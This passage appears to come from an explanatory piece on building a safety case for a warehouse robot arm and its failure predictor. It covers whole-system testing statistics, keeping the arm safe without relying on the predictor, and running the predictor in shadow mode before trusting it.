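The company can avoid part of this work by testing the arm and the predictor as one system. It would run the arm only when the predictor clears it and count the failures, without having to show how many failures the predictor catches. It also wouldn't need to multiply failure rates, because the measured rate would already include the effect of any common cause present in the tests. If 299 cleared runs in a row succeeded, the failure rate of cleared runs would be below 1% with 95% confidence. But the hypothetical predictor described earlier leaves a failure rate of 0.7%, so it would have only about a 12% chance of passing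 that test. A realistic test would have to allow some failures and include more runs.

Until such a test is complete, the warehouse can use the predictor without relying on it in the safety case. The arm, its monitor and its fallback would have to be safe enough without the predictor, which might mean running the arm only in bright light and with a supervisor. A poor predictor would then give some runs to a person unnecessarily, but it couldn't make the arm fail more often. The developers could also begin in shadow mode, recording the predictor's forecasts without acting on them. They would see the outcome of every run, including those the predictor would have blocked, and could add the predictor to the safety case once the record was good enough.
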